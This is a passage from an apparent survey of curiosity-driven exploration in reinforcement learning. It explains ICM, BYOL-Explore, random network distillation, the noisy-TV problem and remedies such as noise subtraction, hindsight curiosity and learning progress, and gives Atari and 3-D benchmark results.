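Random features come from a network with random weights that never change. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code from which a second network can rebuild the image, so the code may also keep noise.

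No feature space meets all three criteria, so Burda and colleagues compared four by experiment. On eight Atari games and Mario, pixels did badly in every game. Autoencoder features did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features and were somewhat unstable, so the researchers tested only the latter two on all 48 Atari games. Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Inverse-dynamics features scored higher than random features in 55% of the games.

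That last figure is close to a tie, at about 26 games out of 48. A fair coin gives at least 26 heads in 48 tosses about one time in three. A network that had learned nothing about the games was therefore nearly as good a basis for curiosity as one trained to recognise the agent's actions. Burda and colleagues suggest that Atari images are simple enough for random features to preserve what matters, and that a fixed target is easier to learn. Game score is also an indirect measure of exploration, because a game may not reward exploring.

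Learned features did better when the surroundings changed. Burda and colleagues trained agents on one Mario level and then continued training them on another, still without extrinsic reward. Both kinds of features gave the agent a head start when the new level had the same daytime colours, but only inverse-dynamics features did when it had night-time colours. This is a plausible advantage of learning what the agent can control, but the evidence comes from two pairs of levels in a single game.

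### BYOL-Explore

ICM trains its encoder by guessing actions but takes its reward from predicting features. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) uses a single prediction loss both to train the encoder and to reward the agent. The agent keeps two encoders, one that learns and one that slowly follows it.

The first encoder turns each frame into features, 512 of them for Atari. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, combines these with earlier frames and actions into a summary of the history. A second recurrent network starts from this summary and runs forward for up to eight steps, receiving only the actions the agent went on to take. The agent uses this second network's output to predict the features of each future frame.

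The targets for these predictions come from the second encoder. After every update, its weights φ move 1% of the way towards the first encoder's weights θ:

φ ← 0.99φ + 0.01θ

After 100 updates, about 37% of φ still comes from its old value, so the targets can improve gradually. This is a compromise between learned and stable features.

The agent scales the prediction and its target to length 1 before comparing them. The loss is the squared distance between them, which equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is now the angle between the two. It ranges from 0 when they point in the same direction to 4 when they point in opposite directions. This loss trains the first encoder and the prediction networks. The intrinsic reward for reaching a frame is the sum of the losses on all earlier predictions of that frame. The main version of the agent keeps only the part of the reward that exceeds the reward's running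 average, so that it concentrates on the largest surprises.

If each encoder produced the same features for every input, the prediction error would be zero, as it would be for ICM's forward model. Guo and colleagues explain informally why this doesn't happen. At first, the second encoder produces random features of future frames, and the first has to capture something about the future to predict them. The second encoder gradually learns to encode this information too, which makes its features more useful to predict.

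They tested the agent on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore and on DM-HARD-8, eight 3-D tasks in which the agent must handle objects in the right order to reach an apple. All the curious agents also received the task reward. In the table, 0 is random play and 100 is human level. Scores above 100 count as 100, and each agent's score is the best it reached at any point in training.

| Agent | Atari, ten games | DM-HARD-8 |
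|---|---|---|
| No curiosity | 63.4 | 7.1 |
| ICM | 57.4 | 12.4 |
| Random network distillation | 78.3 | 14.4 |
| BYOL-Explore | 93.6 | 69.9 |
| BYOL-Explore, predicting one step ahead | 97.5 | 50.6 |
| BYOL-Explore, fixed random targets | 6.8 | 19.9 |

BYOL-Explore outscored humans in eight of the ten Atari games and four of the eight 3-D tasks. Earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make real progress on the 3-D tasks. Predicting several steps ahead helped in the 3-D tasks, where the agent sees only what is in front of it, but was unnecessary for human-level play in most of the Atari games. With no task reward, the agent visited more than 20 rooms on average in Montezuma's Revenge.

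In the last row of the table, fixed random targets made the agent perform far worse on Atari than it did with no curiosity. This seems to contradict Burda and colleagues, who found that random features did almost as well as learned ones. One possible reason is that BYOL-Explore's policy shares its encoder with the world model, so random targets also changed the features the policy received. Guo and colleagues varied one setting at a time and didn't try random targets with separate networks.

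The 3-D tasks give clearer evidence. Agents that predicted random targets reached the same maximum score as agents that predicted learned ones in a task that mainly requires moving to the right places, but they scored close to zero in most tasks that require handling objects. Guo and colleagues conclude that predicting random features encourages agents to explore space, while predicting learned features also makes them curious about objects.

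BYOL-Explore still has the noisy-TV problem because its bonus is an expected squared prediction error, as formulated in *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022). In the BYOL-Explore paper, Guo and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with "fairly deterministic dynamics".

### Using the latent state the agent already has

Many recent agents already learn a world model for planning, so a curious agent could predict that model's latent state without needing a separate feature space. Keller and colleagues tried this in DreamerV3, an agent that practises inside its own world model, as part of their comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards. They measured how much exploring beforehand raised the score on a later task, relative to starting from scratch with the same amount of practice. The average gain, as a share of the score of an agent trained on the task throughout, was 17.7% for plain prediction error in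 the latent state, 12.8% for ICM, and only 0.8% for C-TeC, a method with features designed specifically for exploration.

This is evidence against adding a second set of features to a good world model, but it doesn't repeat the 2017 comparison between ICM and pixels, because ICM's features here were built on the latent state, which had already condensed the image. Keller and colleagues also caution that the methods differed in settings and estimators as well as complexity. In one case, a simulated walker that sensed its own joints, an ICM agent reduced the amount of task practice needed more than any other agent did.

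*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning is about what follows from what, so features should capture time and leave out details needed only to reconstruct the image. Its method, C-TeC, trains one encoder on states with actions and another on future states, pulling together the features of pairs from the same trajectory and pushing apart those of unrelated pairs. The reward is the distance between the features of the current step and those of a later state, which is large where the future is hard to predict. Mohamed and colleagues report the widest state coverage so far in mazes, robotic manipulation and the survival game Craftax-Classic, and no loss of performance when they added television noise.

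Both results can be right, because covering many states is different from preparing for a later task. Adapting C-TeC to DreamerV3 may also have put it at a disadvantage. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 85% of the later states C-TeC samples should be more than 15 steps ahead, but the adapted version computes its reward on DreamerV3's imagined trajectories, which are only 15 steps long.

*Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (Santana, Costa and Colombini, 2023) changes the world model itself, dividing it into small competing modules. Some modules represent the present, while others predict the next state. The agent's reward is the mismatch between prediction and reality. The paper reports improvements of over 40% in some of its tests on 18 Atari games. Because the architecture and the feature space change together, these gains don't show that curiosity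 needs elaborate features.

Plain latent error has weaknesses too. *Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis et al., 2026) had simulated robot arms explore to improve their vision, measured by how accurately the robot's network could reconstruct unseen images. The baseline rewarded the robot for images that were hard to reconstruct. Adding latent prediction error to this reward reduced the final reconstruction error by 6.8%, but the robot also learned large, jerky movements. Large movements change the latent state more, which leaves more room for prediction error whether or not the robot learns from them.

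Zarifis and colleagues therefore trained another small network to estimate the usual error for a given state and action, and rewarded only the error above that estimate. The movements became smoother and the reduction grew to 14.5%. Across three runs, the standard deviation was 1.8% of the mean for the baseline and 4.1% for the adjusted method, so the larger improvement is much more convincing than the smaller one.

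Latent error can also vanish too early. *What You Think is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies BYOL-Explore's slow-copy targets to an agent that describes the next scene in words before it acts. A small network translates the description into image features, and its error is the intrinsic reward. This network soon learned superficial ways to match the targets, so the reward vanished while the image encoder was still learning, an effect that Li and colleagues call "curiosity drain". They reset the small network whenever its error stops changing, so that familiar scenes produce reward again. With sparse task rewards, the full method solved 74% of puzzles in the box-pushing game Sokoban, compared with 61% for an existing method without the curiosity reward.

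## How does random network distillation measure novelty?

ICM and BYOL-Explore reward an agent for errors in predicting what comes next. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) instead used errors in copying the output of a network with random weights, a task that doesn't involve predicting the future.

### Copying a random network

Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. The target network f turns an observation into a list of numbers, and its random weights never change. The predictor network f̂ receives the same observation and learns to produce the same numbers, training only on what the agent has observed. The intrinsic reward for reaching an observation is the remaining copying error:

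r = ‖f̂(xₜ₊₁) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The predictor matches the target network's outputs well on familiar observations and badly on new ones, which makes those outputs useful even though they have no meaning. Neither network receives the agent's action or the previous observation, so the reward is a novelty bonus and does not measure how well the agent understands the effects of its actions.

Burda and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions but keeping the total number of images constant. The zeros stood for situations the agent has met often, and the other digit for a rare one. The predictor's error on new images of the rare digit was lower when it had trained on more examples of that digit.

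In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus rose when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. In one episode, it was highest when the agent took a torch for the first time, after passing through 17 rooms.

The three-room world has only five combinations of room and number, and the predictor soon learns to match the target on all of them. The reward therefore fades even in room C. It also fades in room B, whether or not the agent has learned the rule, because the agent has seen both numbers many times.

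Like a count bonus, the RND bonus shrinks with repeated visits, but it can shrink much faster. Suppose the predictor is a table with one entry per observation, and each visit removes 10% of the entry's error. The squared error then shrinks by a factor of 0.81 per visit. It falls to 12% of its starting value after 10 visits and below a billionth after 100, when a 1/√n bonus would still be at a tenth. By Kolter and Ng's result, a bonus that fades this fast rules out the PAC-MDP guarantee. A real network shares weights between similar observations, so its error doesn't follow such a simple formula.

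### Where prediction errors come from

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

- **Too little data.** This is epistemic uncertainty.
- **Randomness.** This is aleatoric uncertainty, as in room C.
- **A model that doesn't fit the problem.** The predictor lacks necessary information or is too simple, like a model without memory in room B when the numbers alternate.
- **Imperfect training.** The predictor could represent the answer, but training fails to find it.

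Prediction error indicates novelty only when it comes from a lack of data. RND avoids errors from randomness because the target network always gives the same output for the same observation. It avoids errors from an unsuitable model because the designer can choose a target that the predictor can represent. Imperfect training can still cause errors, and noisy observations can still look new.

Random network distillation can measure novelty only if the predictor fails to match the target on observations the agent has never made. A predictor that matched the target everywhere would give a bonus of zero even in places the agent has yet to visit, and such a predictor is possible because the target itself is one. Burda and colleagues argue that ordinary gradient-based training doesn't generalise this well, and they cite the digit experiment as evidence.

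That answer holds for the digits, but a later test on game images was less favourable. In *Self-supervised network distillation*, Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023) collected 2,700 states from Montezuma's Revenge, trained the predictor on earlier ones and found that RND's bonus on later ones decayed towards zero. The target's features differed clearly between rooms but were very similar for states within a room, so the predictor could easily copy them. The objection therefore partly holds in practice, even if no predictor ever copies the target perfectly.

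### Making the bonus usable

The target network can't adapt to the scale of its inputs. If the pixel values vary too little, the target gives almost the same output for every frame. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract each pixel's running average, divide by its running standard deviation and limit the result to between −5 and 5. They first estimate both statistics by running a random agent before training begins.

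The copying error varies in size between games and shrinks during training. To keep the bonus on a consistent scale, the method divides it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return, the discounted sum of future bonuses. When 128 copies of the game run in parallel, the predictor trains on only a random quarter of the experience, so that the bonus doesn't vanish before the policy can learn from it.

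Burda and colleagues also let the intrinsic return continue past "game over" into the next game, as in their large-scale study. They give the example of Alice, who is attempting a difficult jump towards what may be a secret room. If her future reward dropped to zero whenever she died, she might never try, even though she loses only the time it takes to play through familiar rooms again. The return from the game score still stops at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect a reward near the start, die deliberately and repeat this forever.

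The agent therefore learns two value estimates, one for each kind of reward, and adds them:

V = V_extrinsic + V_intrinsic

This also allows a different discount factor for each. The best combination was 0.999 for the game score and 0.99 for the bonus. A reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 61% at 0.999. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play.

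Among agents trained on the bonus alone, those whose intrinsic returns continued past "game over" found more rooms, and one run reached 21 of the level's 24. When agents also received the game score, continuing the returns still led them to more rooms but hardly changed their average score. Having two value estimates helped only because it allowed the two rewards to have different time horizons.

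### The 2018 scores

Burda and colleagues trained agents for 1.97 billion frames on six Atari games with very sparse rewards. They compared RND with its underlying learning algorithm, PPO, and with a forward-dynamics bonus that used random features, as in the large-scale study. Everything else stayed the same.

| Game | No bonus | Forward-dynamics bonus | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
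| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

To the knowledge of Burda and colleagues, RND was the first method to beat the average human on Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The forward-dynamics agent did worse than one with no bonus at all, because it kept moving back and forth between two rooms. When Burda and colleagues repeated their best setting with ten new random seeds, the scores differed greatly from those of the first five. They attribute this variation partly to early choices, such as leaving the first room to the left or to the right.

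RND found no positive reward in Pitfall and only occasionally finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. That level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door but works only once, and the final room lies behind two doors. To reach it, the agent must save two keys instead of using them on easier doors for immediate points. The bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points, so the agent saved enough keys only by chance. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions coordinated over a long time.

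### Does the bonus help in other games?

The 2018 agent combined a new bonus with several other changes and a very long training run, so we can't tell from its score how much the bonus contributed. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) compared several bonuses in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, using the same learning algorithm for each: Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, as was customary, and then tested it on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames each.

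They also tested two methods without a bonus. With ε-greedy, a form of dithering, the agent took 1% of its actions at random after an initial period. NoisyNets adds learned amounts of random noise to the network's weights. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Game | ε-greedy | NoisyNets | Pseudo-counts | ICM | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 2,435 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 5,199 |
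| Venture | 1,592 | 1,646 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,555 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 4,340 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 19,422 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,338 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,246 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 9,719 | 2,229 | 4,936 | 3,232 |

The bonuses clearly helped on Montezuma's Revenge, but RND did barely better there than the pseudo-counts from 2016. In other games, the bonuses' advantage disappeared. Over all 60 games, RND scored higher than ε-greedy in 25 and lower in 34, often by small margins. One of the larger losses was in Chopper Command, where RND scored 2,675 and ε-greedy scored 12,578.

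In the 2018 experiments, PPO without a bonus scored 0 on Venture and 105 on Private Eye. Rainbow with plain ε-greedy reached 1,592 and 26,039 with about a tenth of the frames. A stronger learning algorithm could therefore make progress that had seemed to require a better exploration bonus. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest this is partly because Rainbow's memory replays rare and surprising events more often.

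They also checked whether tuning on Montezuma's Revenge was to blame. When they retuned RND on five easier games, the best bonus weight was the same, so the original tuning hadn't set it too high for those games. Extending training to a billion frames didn't make the bonuses more effective on the hard games either, except that RND improved further on Montezuma's Revenge.

This is strong evidence against judging a bonus by one game, but weaker evidence against RND as a complete method. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues acknowledged in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an earlier version of the study, that they had used only RND's bonus and left out the other techniques critical to its final score. Their agents also used a discount factor of 0.99 for the game score, although Burda and colleagues had found that 0.999 worked much better.

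### Changing the target

Later methods mostly still use the predictor's copying error as the bonus but change what the predictor has to copy. In self-supervised network distillation (SND), Pecháč and colleagues train the target as well as the predictor. Their three variants use different training objectives, but all spread the target's features further apart so that similar states are easier to distinguish. This makes the predictor's task harder, and the bonus lasts longer. However, because the target also changes during training, some of the error can come from those changes rather than from novelty.

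The researchers tested SND on six Atari games and four levels from Procgen, a set of computer-generated games, choosing levels that an ordinary agent couldn't solve. At least one SND variant clearly beat RND in eight of these ten environments. In the platform game Jumper, RND averaged 0.03 points per episode and all three variants scored above 9. But no variant was best everywhere, and two of the three did worse than RND on Gravitar. All methods scored zero on Pitfall, where moving creatures kept the bonus high in rooms the agent had already visited.

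*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the random function with several random value functions. Each gives the expected future total of an artificial reward, so an action's correct value depends on where the action leads. The bonus is the largest error among the predictors. It can stay high for a familiar action that leads somewhere unfamiliar, whereas RND's bonus depends only on the observation.

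*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) interprets RND as a simple form of optimism in the face of uncertainty, in which the agent learns a value function for the errors it expects to encounter later. Its method, DEVOTE, uses many random targets instead of one and adds regularisation so that the networks can keep learning as the bonus changes. Both changes were important for reliable exploration in its experiments. RND is also a component of larger agents, such as Never Give Up, which uses it to measure lifelong novelty.

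### Where the games stand now

Montezuma's Revenge is still difficult for an agent that learns from a single, uninterrupted stream of play. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) report that their agent, Wayfarer, averaged 4,187 points after 200 million frames, which is close to the human average. DreamerV3 averaged 1,829. Wayfarer learns extended behaviours, such as crossing a room and climbing down a ladder, and can choose each as a single decision. It averaged 34,418 on Private Eye, about half the human score. To Lintunen and Machado's knowledge, no agent of this kind has scored above zero on Pitfall.

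Agents that can return to saved positions do much better. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) uses RND's error to guide a search instead of adding it to the reward. The program runs many copies of the game in parallel, and the agent takes random actions in each for a few steps. Copies where the agent died restart from the position of the highest-scoring copy where it survived, with RND error breaking ties. If the agent dies in every copy, the program returns them to earlier positions. A second stage trains a policy on the successful routes, starting near the end of each route and gradually moving the starting point back.

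With their search method, Mhammedi and Cohan achieved the best scores so far on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture without game-specific knowledge, by a wide margin. The search needed about a tenth as much interaction with the game as standard methods that reward novelty. They argue that the standard methods waste effort because the policy has to keep adapting to a bonus that changes as the agent explores. Their method requires a simulator that can restore any saved position, which is rarely possible for a physical robot.

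*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies a similar separation to language models learning to solve mathematics problems. It computes the RND bonus from the model's internal features and alternates rounds of exploration with rounds of optimisation. With the same training budget, this outperformed DAPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for language models.

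## Why do curious agents get stuck on random noise?

An agent that rewards itself for prediction errors has a problem that better learning doesn't solve. Suppose its reward is its surprise, −log p, where p is the probability its world model gave to what happened next. For any action, the expected reward is

entropy of the outcome + gap between the model and the world

The gap, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it shrinks to zero as the model learns. The entropy doesn't shrink, because it is a property of the world. Burda and colleagues write in their large-scale study that with a perfect model, the expected reward is the entropy of the transition. The agent therefore seeks out the most random transitions it can find, which is called the noisy-TV problem. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares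 the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine.

Squared error has the same flaw, with variance in place of entropy, so room C of the three-room world gives a reward of 0.25 per visit forever. A coin that showed 0 or 10 would have the same entropy of 1 bit, but it would give a reward of 25 per visit.

Room B can give only a limited total reward. If the model's error there falls linearly from 0.25 to zero over 100 visits, the agent gets about 12.5 in total, which room C gives every 50 visits. Room B also gives less reward per visit than room C as soon as the model begins to learn the rule. An agent that always chose the room with more reward would therefore leave room B after a few visits, with most of the rule still unlearned.

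### Unpredictable without being random

The world doesn't have to be random for this to happen. A model without memory is stuck with the same constant error when the numbers merely alternate, and Burda and colleagues point out that partial observability or a poor learning algorithm can also lead to exactly the same problem. Two changes to room C show how:

- The number copies a display in a locked room that the agent can't see into.

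- A pseudo-random number generator computes each number from the one before. Anyone who knew the program and its starting value could predict the whole sequence, but the agent's model has almost no chance of working it out from the numbers alone.

Neither case involves a coin flip, but the prediction error still stays at 0.25. The agent would need access to the locked room to predict the copied number, and the generator's sequence might be too hard to predict for any model the agent could train.

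### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues didn't see the problem in the games they used for their large-scale study, so they built an environment to demonstrate it. The agent started in a 3-D maze of nine rooms, as far as possible from a goal worth a reward of 1. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel.

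The television drastically slowed learning for agents that predicted random features and for agents that predicted inverse-dynamics features, the kind used in ICM. Given enough time, some of them still learned to reach the goal consistently. The agents also received the task reward, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent driven only by curiosity would have behaved.

In the random network distillation paper, a forward-dynamics agent moved back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge because the transition was unpredictable, like a noisy TV. Burda and colleagues trained the agent with sticky actions, so the game sometimes ignored its choice and repeated its previous action. Near the edge of a room, one extra step could take the agent into the next room, and it couldn't predict whether that step would happen.

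A small amount of randomness is enough, because the two possible frames are so different. If the game repeats an action with probability q, and D is the distance between the features of the two possible next frames, even the best prediction has an average squared error of

q(1 − q)D²

In the middle of a room, a repeated action moves the character by a few pixels, so D is small, but at the edge it replaces the whole picture, so D is large. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall.

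### Noise that the agent can trigger

The inverse-dynamics features in ICM were meant to keep agents from getting stuck on noise, since their encoder learns to keep only what helps to guess the agent's last action. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes between a television that is already on and one that the agent switches on with a remote control. ICM can learn to ignore the first kind but doesn't filter out the second.

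Suppose room C has a button. The displayed number stays the same until the agent presses the button, which flips the coin again. If the number changes, the agent must have pressed the button, so the inverse model predicts the agent's action more accurately when the encoder keeps the number. The forward model then has to predict that number, and its average error is 0.25 per press.

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young et al., 2021) reports a trap of this kind in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. The banks move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze, and the model can't predict when the dynamite will explode. An agent trained only on inverse-dynamics curiosity drove in and out of the maze endlessly, dropping dynamite. Its game score rose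 because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the amount of maze it covered fell sharply, so the score was a misleading measure of its exploration.

Hou and colleagues measured how much random noise reduced exploration in Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They added an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. An agent with inverse-dynamics features visited 91% of the possible combinations of position and speed without this action, but 13% with it.

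### When does random network distillation resist noise?

The reward from random network distillation (RND) fades in room C because there are only two displays, and the predictor soon learns to match the target network on both.

If a 42 by 42 grid of dots replaces the number, with each dot randomly black or white at every visit, the agent will never see the same grid twice, because there are 2¹⁷⁶⁴ possible grids. The correct output for each grid is still fixed, but the predictor has never trained on the current grid, so its error falls only as far as its training on other grids generalizes.

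*Curiosity in Hindsight* tested the difference in a small maze where each agent saw only the 5 by 5 grid of squares around it. Four moving blocks stood along the route, with a marker behind each to record the agent's progress. The agents received no task reward. The last column of the table is for a noise-resistant version of BYOL-Explore that the paper introduces.

| Source of noise | BYOL-Explore | RND | BYOL-Hindsight |
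|---|---|---|---|
| None | reaches all markers | reaches all, then loses interest | reaches all markers |
| Blocks move at random | rarely gets past the second marker | explores the whole maze | explores the whole maze |
| Static covers a random 25% of frames | does worse | does worse | does as well, after a slower start |
| Static appears when the agent chooses to do nothing | trapped at once | suffers greatly | does as well as without noise |

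A block moving along a line has only a few positions, so RND's prediction error falls as they repeat. Static is different every time. In the third test, three out of every four frames were clean whatever the agent did. In the fourth, the agent could fill its view with static as often as it chose. Each result comes from three runs.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues found the same weakness in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders when they added an action that replaced the next frame with photographs from a large collection. RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity performed best without this action, but both were vulnerable to it. In Hou and colleagues' Mountain Car test, RND's coverage fell from 46% to 28%, a much smaller loss than with inverse-dynamics features.

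*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a milder kind of noise. The agent had to cross four rooms to reach a goal in the opposite corner. In one room, its observation also included a random number between 0 and 11, redrawn at every step. The paper compared an RND agent with a goal-conditioned agent, which is given the goal and heads for states that its learned representation places close to the goal.

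The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent, even after it had found the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues divided all possible observations into 371 cells, 250 of which existed only because of the noise. RND visited 91% of the cells, and the goal-conditioned agent visited 36%. The noise had a modest effect on task success. RND's success rate fell by about 11% from 90%, and the goal-conditioned agent's fell by about 8% from 98%.

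Some of that difference is ordinary novelty seeking. In another version of the maze, the additional number was a direction the agent could move in freely but didn't need to. RND again covered more of the space, 65% compared with 40%, even though nothing in this version was random. The goal-conditioned agent avoids both distractions because it has a goal, which an agent exploring without a task doesn't have.

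### Predicting the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept the prediction-error reward but subtracted an estimate of the noise. Their method, aleatoric mapping agents, gives the world model two outputs for each pixel x: a prediction μ and a variance σ², which is the squared error the model expects to make. In its simplest form, the training loss for one pixel is

(x − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

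The first term penalises a variance that is too small for the actual error, and the second penalises a large variance. If the squared error averages e, the loss is smallest at σ² = e. The intrinsic reward is then

(x − μ)² − ησ²

averaged over the pixels, where η sets how much of the expected noise to subtract.

In room C, σ² settles at 0.25. With η = 1, the average reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the coin flips no longer attract the agent. With η = 2, the value used for Mario and Space Invaders, the average reward is −0.25, so the agent avoids the room. The negative reward could also keep it away from a noisy place where it could still learn something.

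Room B is harder. While the model is still learning the rule, its error there is also large, and σ² can rise to match it. The reward would then disappear before the agent had learned the rule. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to remove only the random part of the error. Their noise estimates may also be unreliable for unfamiliar observations, which are the ones a curious agent looks for.

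The method nevertheless worked well in their own tests. In grid worlds of four and six rooms, they added an action that filled about half of the next observation with random values. An agent rewarded for plain prediction error then visited far fewer states, while the noise-subtracting agent was almost unaffected. In Mario and Space Invaders with the photograph action, the noise-subtracting agent clearly outperformed plain pixel prediction, RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity. Without that action, it did about as well as plain pixel prediction and worse than RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity, probably because it also predicted pixels. In Bank Heist, adding noise subtraction to inverse-dynamics curiosity led the car to cover more of the maze but score fewer points.

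Hou and colleagues got less favourable results when they tested noise subtraction against their own method, which rewards the model's improvement. They used pairs of handwritten digits in which a 0 was always followed by the same image and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Noise subtraction took about 400 training steps to bring the reward for both kinds of pair to zero, compared with about 150 for their method. In the meantime, it gave the random pairs a higher reward, so an agent would have preferred them. In Mountain Car, noise subtraction's coverage fell from 33% to 13% when noise was available. The 33% was already the lowest of the seven methods tested, so the settings may not have suited the task, but the result suggests that noise subtraction needs careful tuning.

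### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

The second repair, from *Curiosity in Hindsight*, measures how well the agent can explain an outcome after seeing it, rather than estimating how much noise there is. The paper illustrates the idea with a bet on a hidden die. A player bets on 6 and loses. The player couldn't have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed a number from 1 to 5, and under the rules any of those numbers loses. A player who didn't know the rules couldn't make this inference, and would have something to learn from more bets.

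The method adds three networks to a prediction-error agent:

1. A generator looks at the situation, the action and the actual outcome, and produces a hindsight variable z.
2. A reconstructor takes the place of the forward model. It receives the situation, the action and z, and tries to reproduce the outcome.
3. A critic estimates how much z depends on the situation and the action.

The intrinsic reward is the reconstruction error times a constant, plus the critic's estimate. The generator and the reconstructor learn to minimize this sum, while the policy learns to find places where it is large.

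Without the critic, z could simply copy the outcome, so the reconstruction would be perfect everywhere and the agent would never receive a reward. The critic penalizes this copying wherever the outcome was predictable. Suppose the numbers in room B alternate between 0 and 1 and the agent remembers the last one. If z contains the new number, z is always 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so it depends on the situation and the reward stays above zero. The reward disappears only when the reconstructor has learned the rule and can produce the number without z. In room C, z can contain the result of the coin flip without penalty, because the flip doesn't depend on anything the agent saw or did.

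*Curiosity in Hindsight* proves that, with a suitable constant, this reward is never smaller than the gap between the model and the world, and that it falls to zero once the networks are optimal. The proof assumes an exact measure of dependence. In practice, the critic can only underestimate this dependence on average, so if it hasn't detected the pattern in room B, the agent receives too little reward for learning that pattern.

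The clearest result comes from Montezuma's Revenge. BYOL-Explore finds most of the rooms when the game is deterministic, but with sticky actions it made almost no progress on curiosity alone. BYOL-Hindsight still found most of the rooms with sticky actions, and it matched BYOL-Explore without them. It also outperformed BYOL-Explore in a large majority of the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, although each of those comparisons used only one run.

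BYOL-Hindsight scored far higher than BYOL-Explore in Bank Heist too, but this is weaker evidence that it explored more. The paper used the game score as its measure, and in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' experiment the trapped agent had the higher score.

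## Can an agent be rewarded for learning instead of for surprise?

Noise subtraction and hindsight both correct prediction error for noise. Schmidhuber's second proposal of 1991, learning progress, rewards the fall in the error instead:

learning progress = earlier error − later error

An agent can measure its learning by comparing its average error on its last ten visits to a room with its average on the ten before. It can also compare the model's error before and after a training update. The table uses the first method and assumes, as before, that the error in room B falls linearly from 0.25 to zero over 100 visits.

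| | Error, visit 50 | Progress, visit 50 | Error, visit 1,000 | Progress, visit 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room B | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Room C | 0.25 | 0 on average | 0.25 | 0 on average |

Only room B gives a reward, which stops soon after the agent has learned the rule.

### A small signal in a noisy measurement

The reward for room C can easily fail to be zero. Suppose the model moves its prediction 10% of the way towards each observed number. If it predicts 0.5 and the coin shows 1, the prediction rises to 0.55 and the error on that flip falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. If the coin shows 0, the prediction drops to 0.45 and the error falls by the same amount. Every flip therefore looks like progress, even though the next one may undo it. For this model the fall is always 19% of the error before the update, so the reward is just prediction error on a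 smaller scale, and the agent gets stuck in room C again.

Testing both versions of the model on a fresh flip removes this bias but leaves a lot of noise. If an update moves the prediction from 0.475 to 0.525, a flip of 1 makes the new version look better by 0.05, and a flip of 0 makes it look worse by 0.05. Real progress in room B is 0.0025 per visit, which is twenty times smaller than this noise. The agent would need about 400 visits to average the noise down to that size, but room B takes only 100 visits to learn.

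A longer gap between the two versions helps. Over 20 visits, progress in room B adds up to 0.05, while the swings in room C only about triple. But the agent has to wait 20 visits before it can notice that it is learning, and it keeps collecting reward for up to 20 visits after it has stopped learning.

### Compression progress

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) proposes testing the model on everything the agent has observed. The agent stores this history and keeps looking for a shorter description of it. Its reward is the number of bits each improvement saves.

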